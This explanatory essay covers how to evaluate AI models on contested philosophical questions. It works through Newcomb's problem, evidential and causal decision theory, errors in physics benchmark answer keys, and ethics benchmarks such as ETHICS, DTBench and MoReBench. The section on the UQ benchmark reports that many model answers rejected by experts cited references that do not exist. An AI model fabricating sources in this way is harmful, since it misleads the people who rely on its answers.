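# Building AI evaluations for questions on which philosophers disagree

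## Newcomb's problem and why its answer cannot simply be marked

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. The most common kind is the benchmark, a set of questions, or items, with an answer key that lists the answers its makers count as correct. A grader, which is either a program or a second model, compares the model's answers with the key, and the score is the share that match. Developers use the scores to compare models. They can also reuse the items or the grader in training, where rewarding the model for an answer that matches the key makes it more likely to answer that way again. An error in the key then affects how the model answers as well as how it is scored.

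Marking against an answer key works when somebody knows the right answers, as in school algebra. Philosophy has many contested questions, on which informed experts still disagree after hearing each other's arguments and have no accepted method of settling who is right. If an evaluator puts one of these in a benchmark, many experts will call the answer in the key wrong, whichever answer it is. Newcomb's problem is a famous example from decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose.

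### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and wants only to end up with as much money as possible. Yesterday a predictor, who is right 99% of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, guessed what the agent would do. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the guess was one-boxing and left it empty otherwise. The agent knows all of this, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box.

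| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick wrote of Newcomb's problem, "To almost everyone it is perfectly clear and obvious what should be done," in a passage that Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) quotes. But he added that people split almost evenly, and that many on each side thought the other half was being silly. When Martin Gardner described the problem in *Scientific American* in 1973, his readers' letters favored one-boxing 5 to 2. Professional philosophers lean toward two-boxing, which about 40% favored in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, compared with 31% for one-boxing.

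Some of the disagreement among lay people may come from misreading the story. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two studies of people without philosophical training, with a majority of one-boxers in the first and a majority of two-boxers in the second. The second study did more to rule out the idea that a choice made today could cause yesterday's prediction. A test item therefore has to rule out that reading explicitly. Philosophers still disagree even though they know the rules of the puzzle.

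### Two sums with different answers

Under both main theories, the agent should choose the option with the higher expected value, which is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The theories differ in which probabilities they use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Its probabilities are conditional on the act. Learning that the agent one-boxes makes it 99% likely that the million is there, and learning that the agent two-boxes makes it 1% likely. If value is proportional to money, the sums are:

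- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The predictor needn't be nearly this accurate. With accuracy *p*, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000*p* and two-boxing is worth 1,000*p* + 1,001,000(1 − *p*). One-boxing is therefore worth more, and the two theories conflict, whenever *p* exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) gave the general threshold as (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

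Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. Taking a box has no effect on its contents, so the chance that the opaque box is full, call it *q*, is the same whichever option the agent takes:

- One-boxing: 1,000,000*q*
- Two-boxing: 1,001,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*) = 1,000,000*q* + 1,000

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever the value of *q*, so an agent who is almost certain that the box is full gets the same advice as one who is almost certain that it is empty.

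A few philosophers, following Ellery Eells, deny that the theories conflict. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, they argue that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already knows whatever the predictor relied on. On this argument, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, so EDT also recommends taking both. Critics answer that many agents lack that much self-knowledge. The usual view remains that EDT recommends one box and CDT two. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) added a third theory, on which an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would yield the best outcome. This theory also favours one-boxing.

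Neither calculation contains an error, so checking the arithmetic won't produce an answer key. Spencer and Wells point out in *Why Take Both Boxes?* that each side typically rejects the other's formula, so appealing to one of the formulas won't produce a key either. Both sides have therefore looked for arguments that don't assume a formula.

### The dominance argument for two-boxing

The two-boxer reasons by cases. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. The agent is better off with both boxes in either case, and so should take both.

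Stated that loosely, the reasoning proves too much. Spencer and Wells describe an extortionist who threatens to smash a driver's windshield unless she pays $10. If the windshield ends up broken, she is $10 better off for not having paid. If it ends up whole, she is again $10 better off for not having paid. Yet of course she should pay, because paying is what keeps the windshield whole. One-boxers and two-boxers agree about this case. The two-boxer responds by restricting the principle to states of the world that the agent cannot influence, and the argument becomes:

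- **P1.** If one option is better than another in every one of a set of states that the agent knows to be outside her causal influence, it is irrational to choose the worse option.
- **P2.** In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better than one-boxing whether the opaque box is full or empty, and the agent knows that she has no influence over which it is.
- **C.** So the agent should take both boxes.

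P2 is part of the story, so the argument depends on P1. The best reply to P1 concerns the meaning of "influence". The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who reasons that she will either pass the exam or fail it, that she has more fun in both cases if she doesn't study, and that she therefore shouldn't study. Her mistake is that passing is not independent of studying. But independence can be causal (studying has no effect on passing) or probabilistic (studying is no evidence of passing). CDT requires only causal independence, which holds in Newcomb's problem. EDT requires probabilistic independence, which does not hold, since the chance of a full box is 99% given one-boxing and 1% given two-boxing. One-boxers therefore think that two-boxers repeat the student's mistake, and two-boxers reply that one-boxers are treating evidence as if it were a cause.

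Two-boxers can strengthen their case by imagining a friend who has looked inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. Whether she saw a million dollars or nothing, she would advise taking both boxes, and the agent knows this without hearing from her. EDT thus recommends going against the advice that the agent knows a better-informed friend would give, which is uncomfortable for a theory of rationality. *Two-boxing is irrational* replies for the one-boxer that someone who has settled on taking both boxes expects to leave with $1,000. It argues that the only aim that could justify the choice is to get more than one *would* have got by one-boxing, and it denies that this aim is intelligible.

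Some two-boxers also criticize P1. Spencer and Wells imagine a reliable predictor who likes to frustrate people. The agent may take box A, box B, or an envelope containing $40. If the predictor expected her to take one of the boxes, that box is empty and the other holds $100. If the predictor expected her to take the envelope, each box holds $50. Because the boxes always hold $100 between them, CDT must value at least one of them at $50 or more, so it never recommends the envelope. Yet an agent who takes either box should expect to find it empty. Spencer and Wells think she should take the envelope, and they turn the case into a counterexample to P1. They remain two-boxers because of a different argument. So even an evaluator who was quite sure that two-boxing is right would be unwise to treat the standard argument for it as the model answer.

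### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have an argument from results. They leave with a million and two-boxers leave with a thousand, so if two-boxers are so clever, why aren't they rich? The quick version says that one-boxing has the higher expected return and that rational people maximize expected return. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, objects that "expected return" here is simply EDT's own formula under another name, so that this version assumes what it sets out to prove. He gives the argument a fairer form, as an inference to the best explanation:

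- **B1.** In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT are richer on average than people who follow CDT.
- **B2.** The best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice there and CDT gives irrational advice.
- **B3.** So EDT gives rational advice in Newcomb's problem, and CDT does not.

Nobody disputes B1, but two-boxers reject B2. Wells argues against it with a variant in which an observer puts a million dollars in the opaque box only for people with blue eyes. Each month, Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box and makes $1 million, while Green, who doesn't, takes both boxes and makes $1,000. Blue is far richer because the observer offered him more, but he loses $1,000 a month by leaving the other box, and Green could not have done better than he did. Wells says the same of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor puts a million in the opaque box for people it expects to take one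 box and leaves it empty for people it expects to take both. Lewis makes the same point in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, writing that "the riches were reserved for the irrational."

This is a good reply, though the parallel isn't exact. Blue knows the colour of his eyes before he chooses, so his choice is no evidence about what is in the box, and under EDT he should take both. In Newcomb's problem, the choice is evidence. Lewis, a firm two-boxer, admitted that his reply could achieve little against a determined opponent, and he called the result a standoff. He wanted both sides to agree at least that a predictor *could* reward irrational choices, but he concluded that a one-boxer can consistently refuse to agree, because under EDT a choice that the agent expects to bring a million is rational for that very reason.

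More recent work asks whether getting rich is a sound test of a decision theory. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, has his two-boxer conclude that the mark of rationality is creating wealth, not possessing it. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a signalling game against an excellent predictor in which a follower of EDT averages 42 units and a follower of one modern version of CDT averages 127. If average winnings settled the matter, this game would count against EDT just as Newcomb's problem counts against CDT. Yet cutting one prize from 400 to below 60 gives EDT the higher average, although that prize plays no part in the one decision where the two theories differ. Weatherson says plainly that he is criticising the argument from winnings and not EDT itself, but his game makes it hard for a defender of EDT to rely on that argument alone.

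### The same problem with a copy

Lewis's 1979 paper shows that the puzzle doesn't depend on an impossible fortune-teller. Two people sit in separate rooms, and each may take $1,000 or leave it. Each also receives $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* leaves the thousand. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by taking the money whatever the other does, but both do worse if both take it than if both leave it. If the other person is a copy of the agent, 99% likely to make the same choice, the copy's choice plays the role of the prediction. The payoffs are the same as in the table above, and the expected values are calculated the same way. Under EDT, the agent should leave the thousand, for an expected $990,000 against $11,000. Under CDT, the agent should take it, since the agent's choice has no effect on the copy's.

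Lewis argued that the prediction doesn't have to come first, so long as the agent cannot affect it. The other player in a prisoner's dilemma doesn't have to be a very good copy of the agent either. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example in which the partner is only 80% likely to make the same choice. Under EDT, the expected sentence is 4 years for confessing and 2.4 for staying silent, while CDT still recommends confessing. Lewis also allowed that the replica might be "a pattern of bits in a computer". This is the ordinary case for AI models, since a developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once. Training can also change which theory a model favors, and *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports such a change in one model trained on games that resemble the prisoner's dilemma.

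*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020), a philosophy paper written as a short play, suggests that intuition about concrete cases will not decide which theory to trust. Professor Causey keeps sticking his finger in electrical outlets and getting shocked. Each outlet has scanned his brain and irrevocably chosen a program, and under either program he does better by touching it. Professor Evidentia wants to give a visitor a painful shock for the visitor's own good, because a machine gave the visitor twenty shocks last week if it predicted that Evidentia would now refrain. Both professors seem insane. But the two situations have the same structure, so anyone who condemns one choice ought to approve of the other. Elga thinks the details mislead intuition in at least one of the stories, and that each side should explain where. He does not infer that both theories are false.

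### Four answers and one key

Suppose an evaluation gives four models Newcomb's problem, and each states its credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, that one-boxing is the rational choice.

| Answer | What it says | Credence in one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| A | Take only the opaque box, because one-boxers get rich. | 0.95 |
| B | Take both boxes, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. | 0.05 |
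| C | Philosophers disagree about this. (It gives no reasons for either side.) | 0.5 |
| D | EDT recommends one box, because the choice is strong evidence about the contents. CDT recommends both, because the choice cannot change them. They part over P1: whether an agent must take the option that pays more in every state she cannot influence. On balance, one-box. | 0.6 |

An ordinary answer key allows only one verdict. If the key is "one-box", A is marked right, B is marked wrong, and C is marked wrong for not choosing. D is also marked right if the grader treats its leaning as its answer. If the key is "two-box", B is marked right and the other three wrong. The answers are the same in both cases, so the marks differ only because of the key writer's opinion on a substantive question. P2 is part of the story, so a writer who enters "one-box" has rejected P1, which many decision theorists regard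 as close to self-evident. A writer who enters "two-box" has, on the usual reading, rejected EDT.

*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* (2026) describes an informal test of seven models current early that year, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. All seven one-boxed. Marking them against an answer key would have passed or failed all seven, depending on which answer the key counted as correct, and would have given the evaluator no evidence about which of them reasons better.

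The models did differ when the tester asked whether their answer would change if the large prize were $1,001 instead of a million. At 99% accuracy, one-boxing is then worth about $991 by EDT's sum and two-boxing about $1,010, so EDT and CDT agree on taking both boxes. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched. The tester did not specify the predictor's accuracy in the question, and one-boxing still wins by a dollar against a perfect predictor, so sticking with one box was not clearly a mistake. But Grok worked out roughly the same two figures as DeepSeek and still chose one box. On the original problem, DeepSeek and Grok would have received the same mark under a key that lists only verdicts.

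An evaluator can decline to mark the question. According to Epoch AI, DTBench, a benchmark of decision-theory questions, leaves 130 of its items unmarked. This avoids taking a side, but it gives D no more credit than C.

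## Wrong, ambiguous, unsolved and contested answer keys

Experts can object to an answer key for several reasons, and leaving the item unmarked is only sometimes the right response. The key may contain an error that experts acknowledge once someone points it out. The item may be ambiguous, so experts give different answers only because they read it differently. The question may be unsolved, meaning that nobody knows the answer but everybody agrees on what would settle it, such as a proof or a measurement. If none of these applies, the question is contested.

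An evaluator can tell these cases apart by gathering experts who disagree about an item and asking three questions in order.

| Question | If yes, the trouble is | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Do they all give up the key's answer once someone shows them a mistake in it? | An error | Correct the key |
| Do they agree once the wording is precise? | An ambiguity | Rewrite the item |
| Do they agree on what would settle the question? | An unsolved question | Screen answers until someone settles it |
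| (No to all three) | A contested question | Grade something other than the verdict |

The test depends on how experts respond, so the evaluator doesn't have to know who is right. But the experts must include people from every camp. A convinced two-boxer thinks the key "one-box" is wrong, so a group of only two-boxers would classify the key to Newcomb's problem as an error. The result can also change if someone finds an argument that persuades the other side.

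### Errors in physics benchmarks

Plain errors in answer keys are common even in subjects where nobody doubts that right answers exist. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-mark six physics benchmarks. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 502 questions from four of the benchmarks and collected the 250 on which the benchmark's own grader had rejected every attempt. For each of these, physics PhD students read the question, the official solution, the model's answer and a preliminary review by an AI, and decided what had gone wrong.

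| Benchmark | Questions marked wrong | Faulty question or key | Faulty grading | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Model error accounted for about 5% of the cases. In another 38%, the key was right and the grader misapplied it. PHYBench's grader, for example, gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity. In the remaining 57%, the question or the official solution was flawed.

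One of those faults is a simple arithmetic error in HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level academic knowledge. The question asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between two stars. The answer key gave −√2, but the correct answer is 2 − √2. The official solution had the right algebra, and the error came in its last line. No physicist would defend the key after seeing that the ratio can't be negative, since a cosine never exceeds 1.

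The percentages are less certain than that example. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and gave different labels to 56 of them, which a third review settled. So careful reviewers can easily disagree about a question that isn't contested. The AI's preliminary review may also have pulled reviewers toward the same label. The students looked only at questions the model had failed, so they couldn't catch a bad key that the model's answer matched.

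This last problem doesn't affect the other two benchmarks, because specialists checked every question in the sample regardless of how the model had answered. They found faults in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and in 21 of the 56 questions they reviewed from CritPt, a set of research-level problems.

GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the corrections. Part of the rise came from Ansari and colleagues dropping 86 questions that the model had failed, so the new score is only as reliable as the reviewers' judgment that those questions were faulty.

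### Ambiguity, in physics and in Newcomb's problem

Ansari and colleagues count ambiguous questions together with wrong solutions, but the two need different repairs. A CritPt question asks for the lowest energy of a lattice of interacting spins without giving the formula for the energy. Physicists use two conventions for such formulas, which lead to correct answers that differ by a factor of four. A specialist added the formula to the question, which left only one correct answer.

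Newcomb's problem can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the only information in an item is that the contents of the opaque box depend on a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The right choice may depend on how the predictor works.

| How the predictor works | CDT recommends | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the choice, then fills or empties the opaque box | One box | One box |
| Guesses "one box" for everybody, and 99% of people take one box | Both boxes | Both boxes |
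| Guessed yesterday from a brain scan, and is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers | Both boxes | One box |

If the predictor in Newcomb's problem acts after watching the player choose, taking both boxes makes the million disappear, so even CDT recommends taking one. If 99% of people take one box, a predictor who guesses "one box" for everybody is right 99% of the time. The opaque box is then full even for people who take both, who get $1,001,000 instead of the $1,000,000 they would get from one box, so both EDT and CDT recommend taking both.

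Two philosophers who imagined different predictors could therefore give opposite answers without actually disagreeing. But even when the story includes the brain scan and every other detail, philosophers still disagree. An evaluator has to remove the ambiguity to find out whether the question is contested. This one is, which is why the full story specifies the predictor's timing and accuracy.

### Unsolved questions and the UQ benchmark

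An unsolved question has no answer key yet, but experts know how they would recognize a correct answer. Two mathematicians may disagree about whether a conjecture is true, but both will accept a proof once they have checked it.

To build the benchmark in *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They used rules about age, views and votes to cut these to 33,916. Language models then cut them to 7,685 by checking, among other things, whether each question was well defined and whether its answer was objective and verifiable. Human reviewers picked the final 500. The check for well-defined questions removes ambiguous ones. The check for objective answers ought to remove contested ones, including a Newcomb item worded carefully enough to pass as well defined.

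With no key to mark against, UQ uses language models as validators, which try to throw out wrong answers before human experts look at the rest. The standard validator has three stages:

1. It works out from the answer what the question must have been, and compares this with the real question.
2. It looks for factual, arithmetical and logical errors.
3. It judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

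The validator runs each check three times and rejects the answer if any run returns a negative verdict. The design assumes that checking an answer is easier than finding one. OpenAI's o3 model answered about 20% of a sample of hard questions correctly, but judged other models' answers correctly 65% of the time.

Nie and colleagues tested validators on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which does have an answer key. The most precise design required two models to approve an answer. Only 40% of the answers it approved were right, and it approved only about a quarter of the right answers. Its overall accuracy was 85%, slightly below the 87% that a validator would have scored by rejecting everything, since only about 13% of the answers were right. However, Ansari and colleagues found many faults in the physics part of the same exam, so some of the approved answers that didn't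 match the key may have been correct.

The standard validator approved at least one model's answer to 144 of UQ's 500 questions. By September 2025, human experts had checked 91 of these questions and found that 10 had been solved. Many of the answers they rejected cited references that don't exist. This rate probably slightly understates the models' performance, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. A later leaderboard on UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* page shows GPT-5 passing the validator on 88 questions, more than any model in the original paper, but the number of solved questions is still 10.

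Validators of different strengths also ranked the same models in different orders, so Nie and colleagues leave the final ranking to human verification. This procedure works only if somebody can eventually recognize a right answer. A validator could confirm that answers A and B both address Newcomb's problem and calculate correctly. But the human expert who then chose between them would be a one-boxer or a two-boxer, and many philosophers would reject the choice.

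### Three readings of a contested question

Newcomb's problem gets a "no" at every step of the test. Neither side has made a slip, and careful wording doesn't end the dispute. An experiment wouldn't settle it either. Researchers could run the problem a million times, using a copy of a computer program to predict what the program will do. The one-boxing programs would end up richer, but two-boxers already expect that. A computer-checked proof wouldn't help, because each side's recommendation already follows from its own formula.

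The reason such a question resists an answer is also disputed. One possibility is that it has a single true answer and nobody has found it, or at least nobody has found a way to convince the others. In that case, either A or B has the right verdict, and an ordinary key would be the best way to grade them if we could trust anyone to write it. Until then, an evaluator can ask models for a credence instead of a bare verdict and grade the quality of their arguments. This possibility also gives the best reason for distributional scoring, which grades an answer by how closely it matches the spread of expert views. Those views are some evidence of what is true, though not much when philosophers are as divided as they are over Newcomb's problem.

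Another possibility is that correctness depends on a standpoint. "One-boxing is rational" would then be like "it is noon", which is true in one place and false in another. This favors theory-relative scoring, which marks an answer by what a named theory implies. On this reading, answers A and B are both incomplete because neither names the theory it relies on. Answer D names EDT and CDT and correctly states what each recommends. Only its closing advice to one-box isn't tied to a theory.

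There may also be no fact to get right. Someone who calls one-boxing rational may be endorsing a way of choosing rather than describing anything. Or they may be trying to describe something that doesn't exist, in which case both their claim and the two-boxer's are false. In either case, expert opinion is evidence only of what experts think. An evaluator can still check whether a model's answers are consistent and whether its factual claims are true, and can record which side it takes without marking that side right or wrong.

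The form of a question can accidentally rule out the view that no choice is rational. If a model gives a credence of 0.6 that one-boxing is the rational choice in Newcomb's problem, an evaluator will normally assume that it gives two-boxing the other 0.4. But someone who thinks that no choice is ever rational should give both a credence of 0.

### Where moral benchmarks get their keys

Ethics has far more benchmarks than decision theory, and most of their makers have assumed that an answer key is available. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested language models on ethics. Of these, 52 (75%) compared the models' judgments with a reference standard. The sources of these standards included crowd workers recruited online, experts and AI models. Many of the scenarios came from psychological questionnaires, trolley problems, or a Reddit forum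 where people describe a personal conflict and strangers vote on who was in the wrong.

Other kinds of grading were less common. Twenty-eight papers (41%) checked whether a model judged similar cases consistently, and 27 (39%) assessed the quality of its reasoning. Only 10 (15%) checked whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning within acceptable bounds whether or not it matched a particular answer.

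Snoswell and colleagues think that moral ground truth is out of reach except in extreme cases, and that collecting more votes won't provide it. Different ways of combining people's judgments give different results, and the combined judgments can contradict each other even when each person is consistent. Suppose someone writing an answer key asks three people whether Tom promised to help a friend, whether breaking that promise would be wrong, and whether Tom acted wrongly by staying at home instead. Ann says yes to all three. Ben thinks Tom promised but that breaking the promise was fine. Cal thinks breaking it would have been wrong but that Tom never promised. So Ben and Cal both say Tom did nothing wrong. By majority vote, Tom made the promise, breaking it would be wrong, and he did nothing wrong by staying at home, so a model could get full marks on this key only by contradicting itself.

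### Does an ethics benchmark assume moral realism?

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, object to the whole practice, however the makers collect their labels. They argue that it takes for granted a position in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether anything makes them true. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

- **M1.** A benchmark can measure whether answers are correct only if there is a ground truth to compare them with.
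- **M2.** The makers of ethics benchmarks set out to measure whether answers are morally correct.
- **M3.** So they assume that there are moral facts and that people can know them.
- **M4.** Whether there are moral facts is itself in dispute among experts.
- **C.** So the makers rely on a disputed position that they have not defended.

M4 is hard to deny. Moral realists hold that "murder is wrong" reports a fact, but non-cognitivists hold that moral claims are neither true nor false, and error theorists hold that they are all false. Most philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey lean toward realism, though a sizeable minority don't.

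The conclusion is that the makers owe a defense, not that no defense exists. LaCroix and Luccioni also make the stronger claim that benchmarking ethics is impossible, but M1 to M4 don't establish it. If realism is true and we know some moral facts, a key could list them. To cover that case, LaCroix and Luccioni add that no dataset can include all the rare situations a deployed system may meet. This is a serious limitation, but driving benchmarks have it too, and nobody concludes from it that a car's braking can't be measured.

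The step to M3 is also open to question, because a key may have a ground truth without describing anything real. In the published 2025 version of their paper, LaCroix and Luccioni consider the example of unicorns, which don't exist, though we can test whether an image classifier tells them from horses. They reply that the pictures are real and that people agree on what counts as a unicorn. If there are no moral facts, they say, the only data available are about preferences, values or conventions. A benchmark built on such data measures a proxy, and a company that advertised a high score as proof that its model is ethical would mislead people.

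That is a good objection to the advertisement, but not to measuring agreement with an openly named standard. LaCroix and Luccioni's own draft recommends claims of the form "Model M aligns with the set of values, V, in context, C." A realist and an error theorist can check such a claim together. The same change of wording helps with Newcomb's problem. If the key says "CDT recommends two boxes" instead of "two-box", its writer doesn't have to assume that there is a fact about which choice is rational or that they know it.

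Naming a standard doesn't guarantee that the answer key fits it. ETHICS is a widely used moral benchmark with separate parts for utilitarianism, deontology (the ethics of duties) and virtue ethics. For *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who both have professional training in philosophy, relabeled 100 random items from each part. They disagreed with the crowd workers' labels on 19% of the utilitarian items. They also judged that 17% of the utilitarian items and 8% of the deontological ones were ambiguous because they needed more context to be answerable. It is less clear whether the disputed 19% are errors, since two philosophers are a small panel and nobody presented their reasons to the crowd workers.

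They found a deeper problem with the utilitarian items, which ask how pleasant a situation is. Only hedonists, who think that pleasure and pain are all that matters, would accept that as the whole of utilitarianism. A utilitarian who cares whether people get what they want could reject many of the key's answers without giving up the theory.

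## Scoring an answer relative to a theory

Theory-relative scoring develops the idea behind the separate parts of ETHICS. The evaluator replaces "What should you do?" with "What does theory T recommend?" One-boxers and two-boxers can then agree on an answer key for Newcomb's problem, much as an atheist and a Calvinist can agree on how to mark an exam about what Calvin taught. But the evaluator has to state T precisely enough for it to have definite implications. The version of utilitarianism in ETHICS is not that precise.

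### Newcomb's problem with the theories named

The rewritten item keeps the whole story of the boxes but ends with new questions about what EDT and CDT each recommend and why. Suppose each correct recommendation earns one mark and each correct reason another, for a maximum of four. A strict grader credits a recommendation or reason only if the answer attributes it to a named theory, while a lenient grader doesn't require the name.

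| Answer | Strict | Lenient | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | One-boxing is EDT's recommendation. "One-boxers get rich" is an argument for EDT, not EDT's own reason, which is that the choice is evidence about the box. |
| B | 0 | 2 | It gives CDT's recommendation and reason without mentioning CDT. |
| C | 0 | 0 | It says nothing about what either theory recommends. |
| D | 4 | 4 | It gives both recommendations and both reasons. |

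Lenient marking requires the evaluator to guess which theory, if any, the model used. Answer A fits functional decision theory as well as EDT, and someone who has never heard of decision theory could also write it. Strict marking avoids the guess, but A, B and C answered a question that didn't mention a theory, so their zeros are not evidence that the models don't understand EDT and CDT. To test that, the evaluator has to ask them the new question.

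Only D contains enough to mark in full. Its closing advice to one-box and its credence of 0.6 do not affect its mark. A version of D that ended by recommending both boxes would also get four marks, whereas under an ordinary answer key, one version would pass and the other would fail.

### DTBench's two kinds of question

DTBench has 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents, such as its copies, will do. An answer key covers 407 of the questions, and the other 130 are unmarked. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote the vast majority of the questions from scratch, so they are unlikely to appear in textbooks a model was trained on. Emery Cooper, another specialist, independently checked every answer.

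The 407 are capability questions, which have answers that all sides accept. Random guessing would score 40% on them, so most must offer only two or three options. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's makers believe that a perfect or nearly perfect score is possible. They could hardly expect that if their answer key depended on a disputed answer to Newcomb's problem. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combine these questions with two other tests. They report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly, or about 399 of the 407, so these questions can no longer distinguish much between the strongest models.

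However, two experts are a small panel, and Oesterheld and Cooper both work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, so they may interpret a theory's implications in the same way. If a committed one-boxer and a committed two-boxer had checked the answer key separately, their agreement would be better evidence that both camps accept it.

The other 130 are attitude questions, which only record the side a model takes, for example on whether to one-box in Newcomb's problem. For these, Epoch AI records the share of a model's answers that match EDT's recommendation. Suppose a model sides with EDT on 91 and with CDT on the other 39. An evaluator could call this 70% accuracy only by assuming that EDT is true, and a defender of CDT could equally call it 30%. Both could accept the description "70% agreement with EDT".

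A model can agree with EDT's recommendations without accepting EDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory, which, like EDT, recommends one-boxing, 100 times out of 100. The post sorts the attitude answers into those that agree with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither, and uses these categories to track a shift after training.

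Attitudes and capabilities are also related. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* recounts a 2024 finding by Oesterheld and colleagues that models with better decision-theoretic capabilities were more likely to one-box. This doesn't show that one-boxing is the smarter choice, because someone can work out perfectly what each theory recommends and still accept either one. Professional philosophers understand the theories too, and they lean toward two-boxing.

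### Five moral theories in MoReBench

Most moral theories are less precise than EDT and CDT, so it is harder to say what they imply. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write 23,018 marking criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas. Each expert weights their criteria from −3 to +3, and another expert reviews the list. A language model then marks each criterion as met or not met by a response. A response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100.

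These criteria are meant to be neutral between moral theories, which is difficult to achieve. In one dilemma, a climber on a Himalayan research expedition shows early signs of altitude sickness, and the leader must choose between turning back and pushing on for data that might help patients short of oxygen. An answer loses three points for claiming categorically that one option is universally correct, even though a strict Kantian might make exactly that claim.

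In a separate part of the benchmark, the experts wrote the criteria for each scenario from within one theory instead of trying to make them neutral. This part has 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories. The model receives the scenario and the name and a one-paragraph definition of the theory, and has to reason and decide according to that theory.

| Theory | The right act, according to the definition | Scores of 14 models |
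|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | Follows a principle that the agent could consistently decide everyone should act on | Mean 65.9 |
| Benthamite act utilitarianism | Produces the greatest balance of good over bad for everyone affected | Mean 64.8 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | Is what a truly virtuous person would do | Mean 58.0, range 27.9 to 74.7 |
| Gauthierian contractarianism | Complies with rules that rational, self-interested bargainers would agree to | Mean 56.7, range 27.3 to 72.2 |
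| Scanlonian contractualism | Is allowed by principles that nobody could reasonably reject | Range 41.3 to 72.0 |

The same remark can deserve different marks under different theories. On the Himalayan case, "the data could help thousands of patients" is a strong point under act utilitarianism, which adds up everybody's benefits. It counts for much less under Scanlonian contractualism, because the definition given to the model requires comparing individuals' strongest complaints, not adding benefits across people.

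Chiu and colleagues avoid the mistake that ETHICS made with utilitarianism. Their definition lets well-being consist of happiness, satisfied preferences, met needs or something else, so it doesn't exclude utilitarians who aren't hedonists. The label "Benthamite" is odd, since Jeremy Bentham was a hedonist. Because the definition is so broad, it also doesn't determine whether an act is right if the act makes people happier but frustrates their preferences.

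Models scored significantly better on the Kantian and utilitarian scenarios than on those for virtue ethics and contractarianism. Chiu and colleagues suggest that academic writing may discuss Kantian ethics and utilitarianism more often, or that training on human preferences may favor them. But each theory had its own criteria, and the experts may have written harder ones for some theories. Google's Gemini models had the lowest scores on virtue ethics and contractarianism, but those scores call for some caution. Chiu and colleagues mainly graded the models' written thinking, and for closed models such as Gemini they generally had only a summary of it, which can omit considerations the model took into account.

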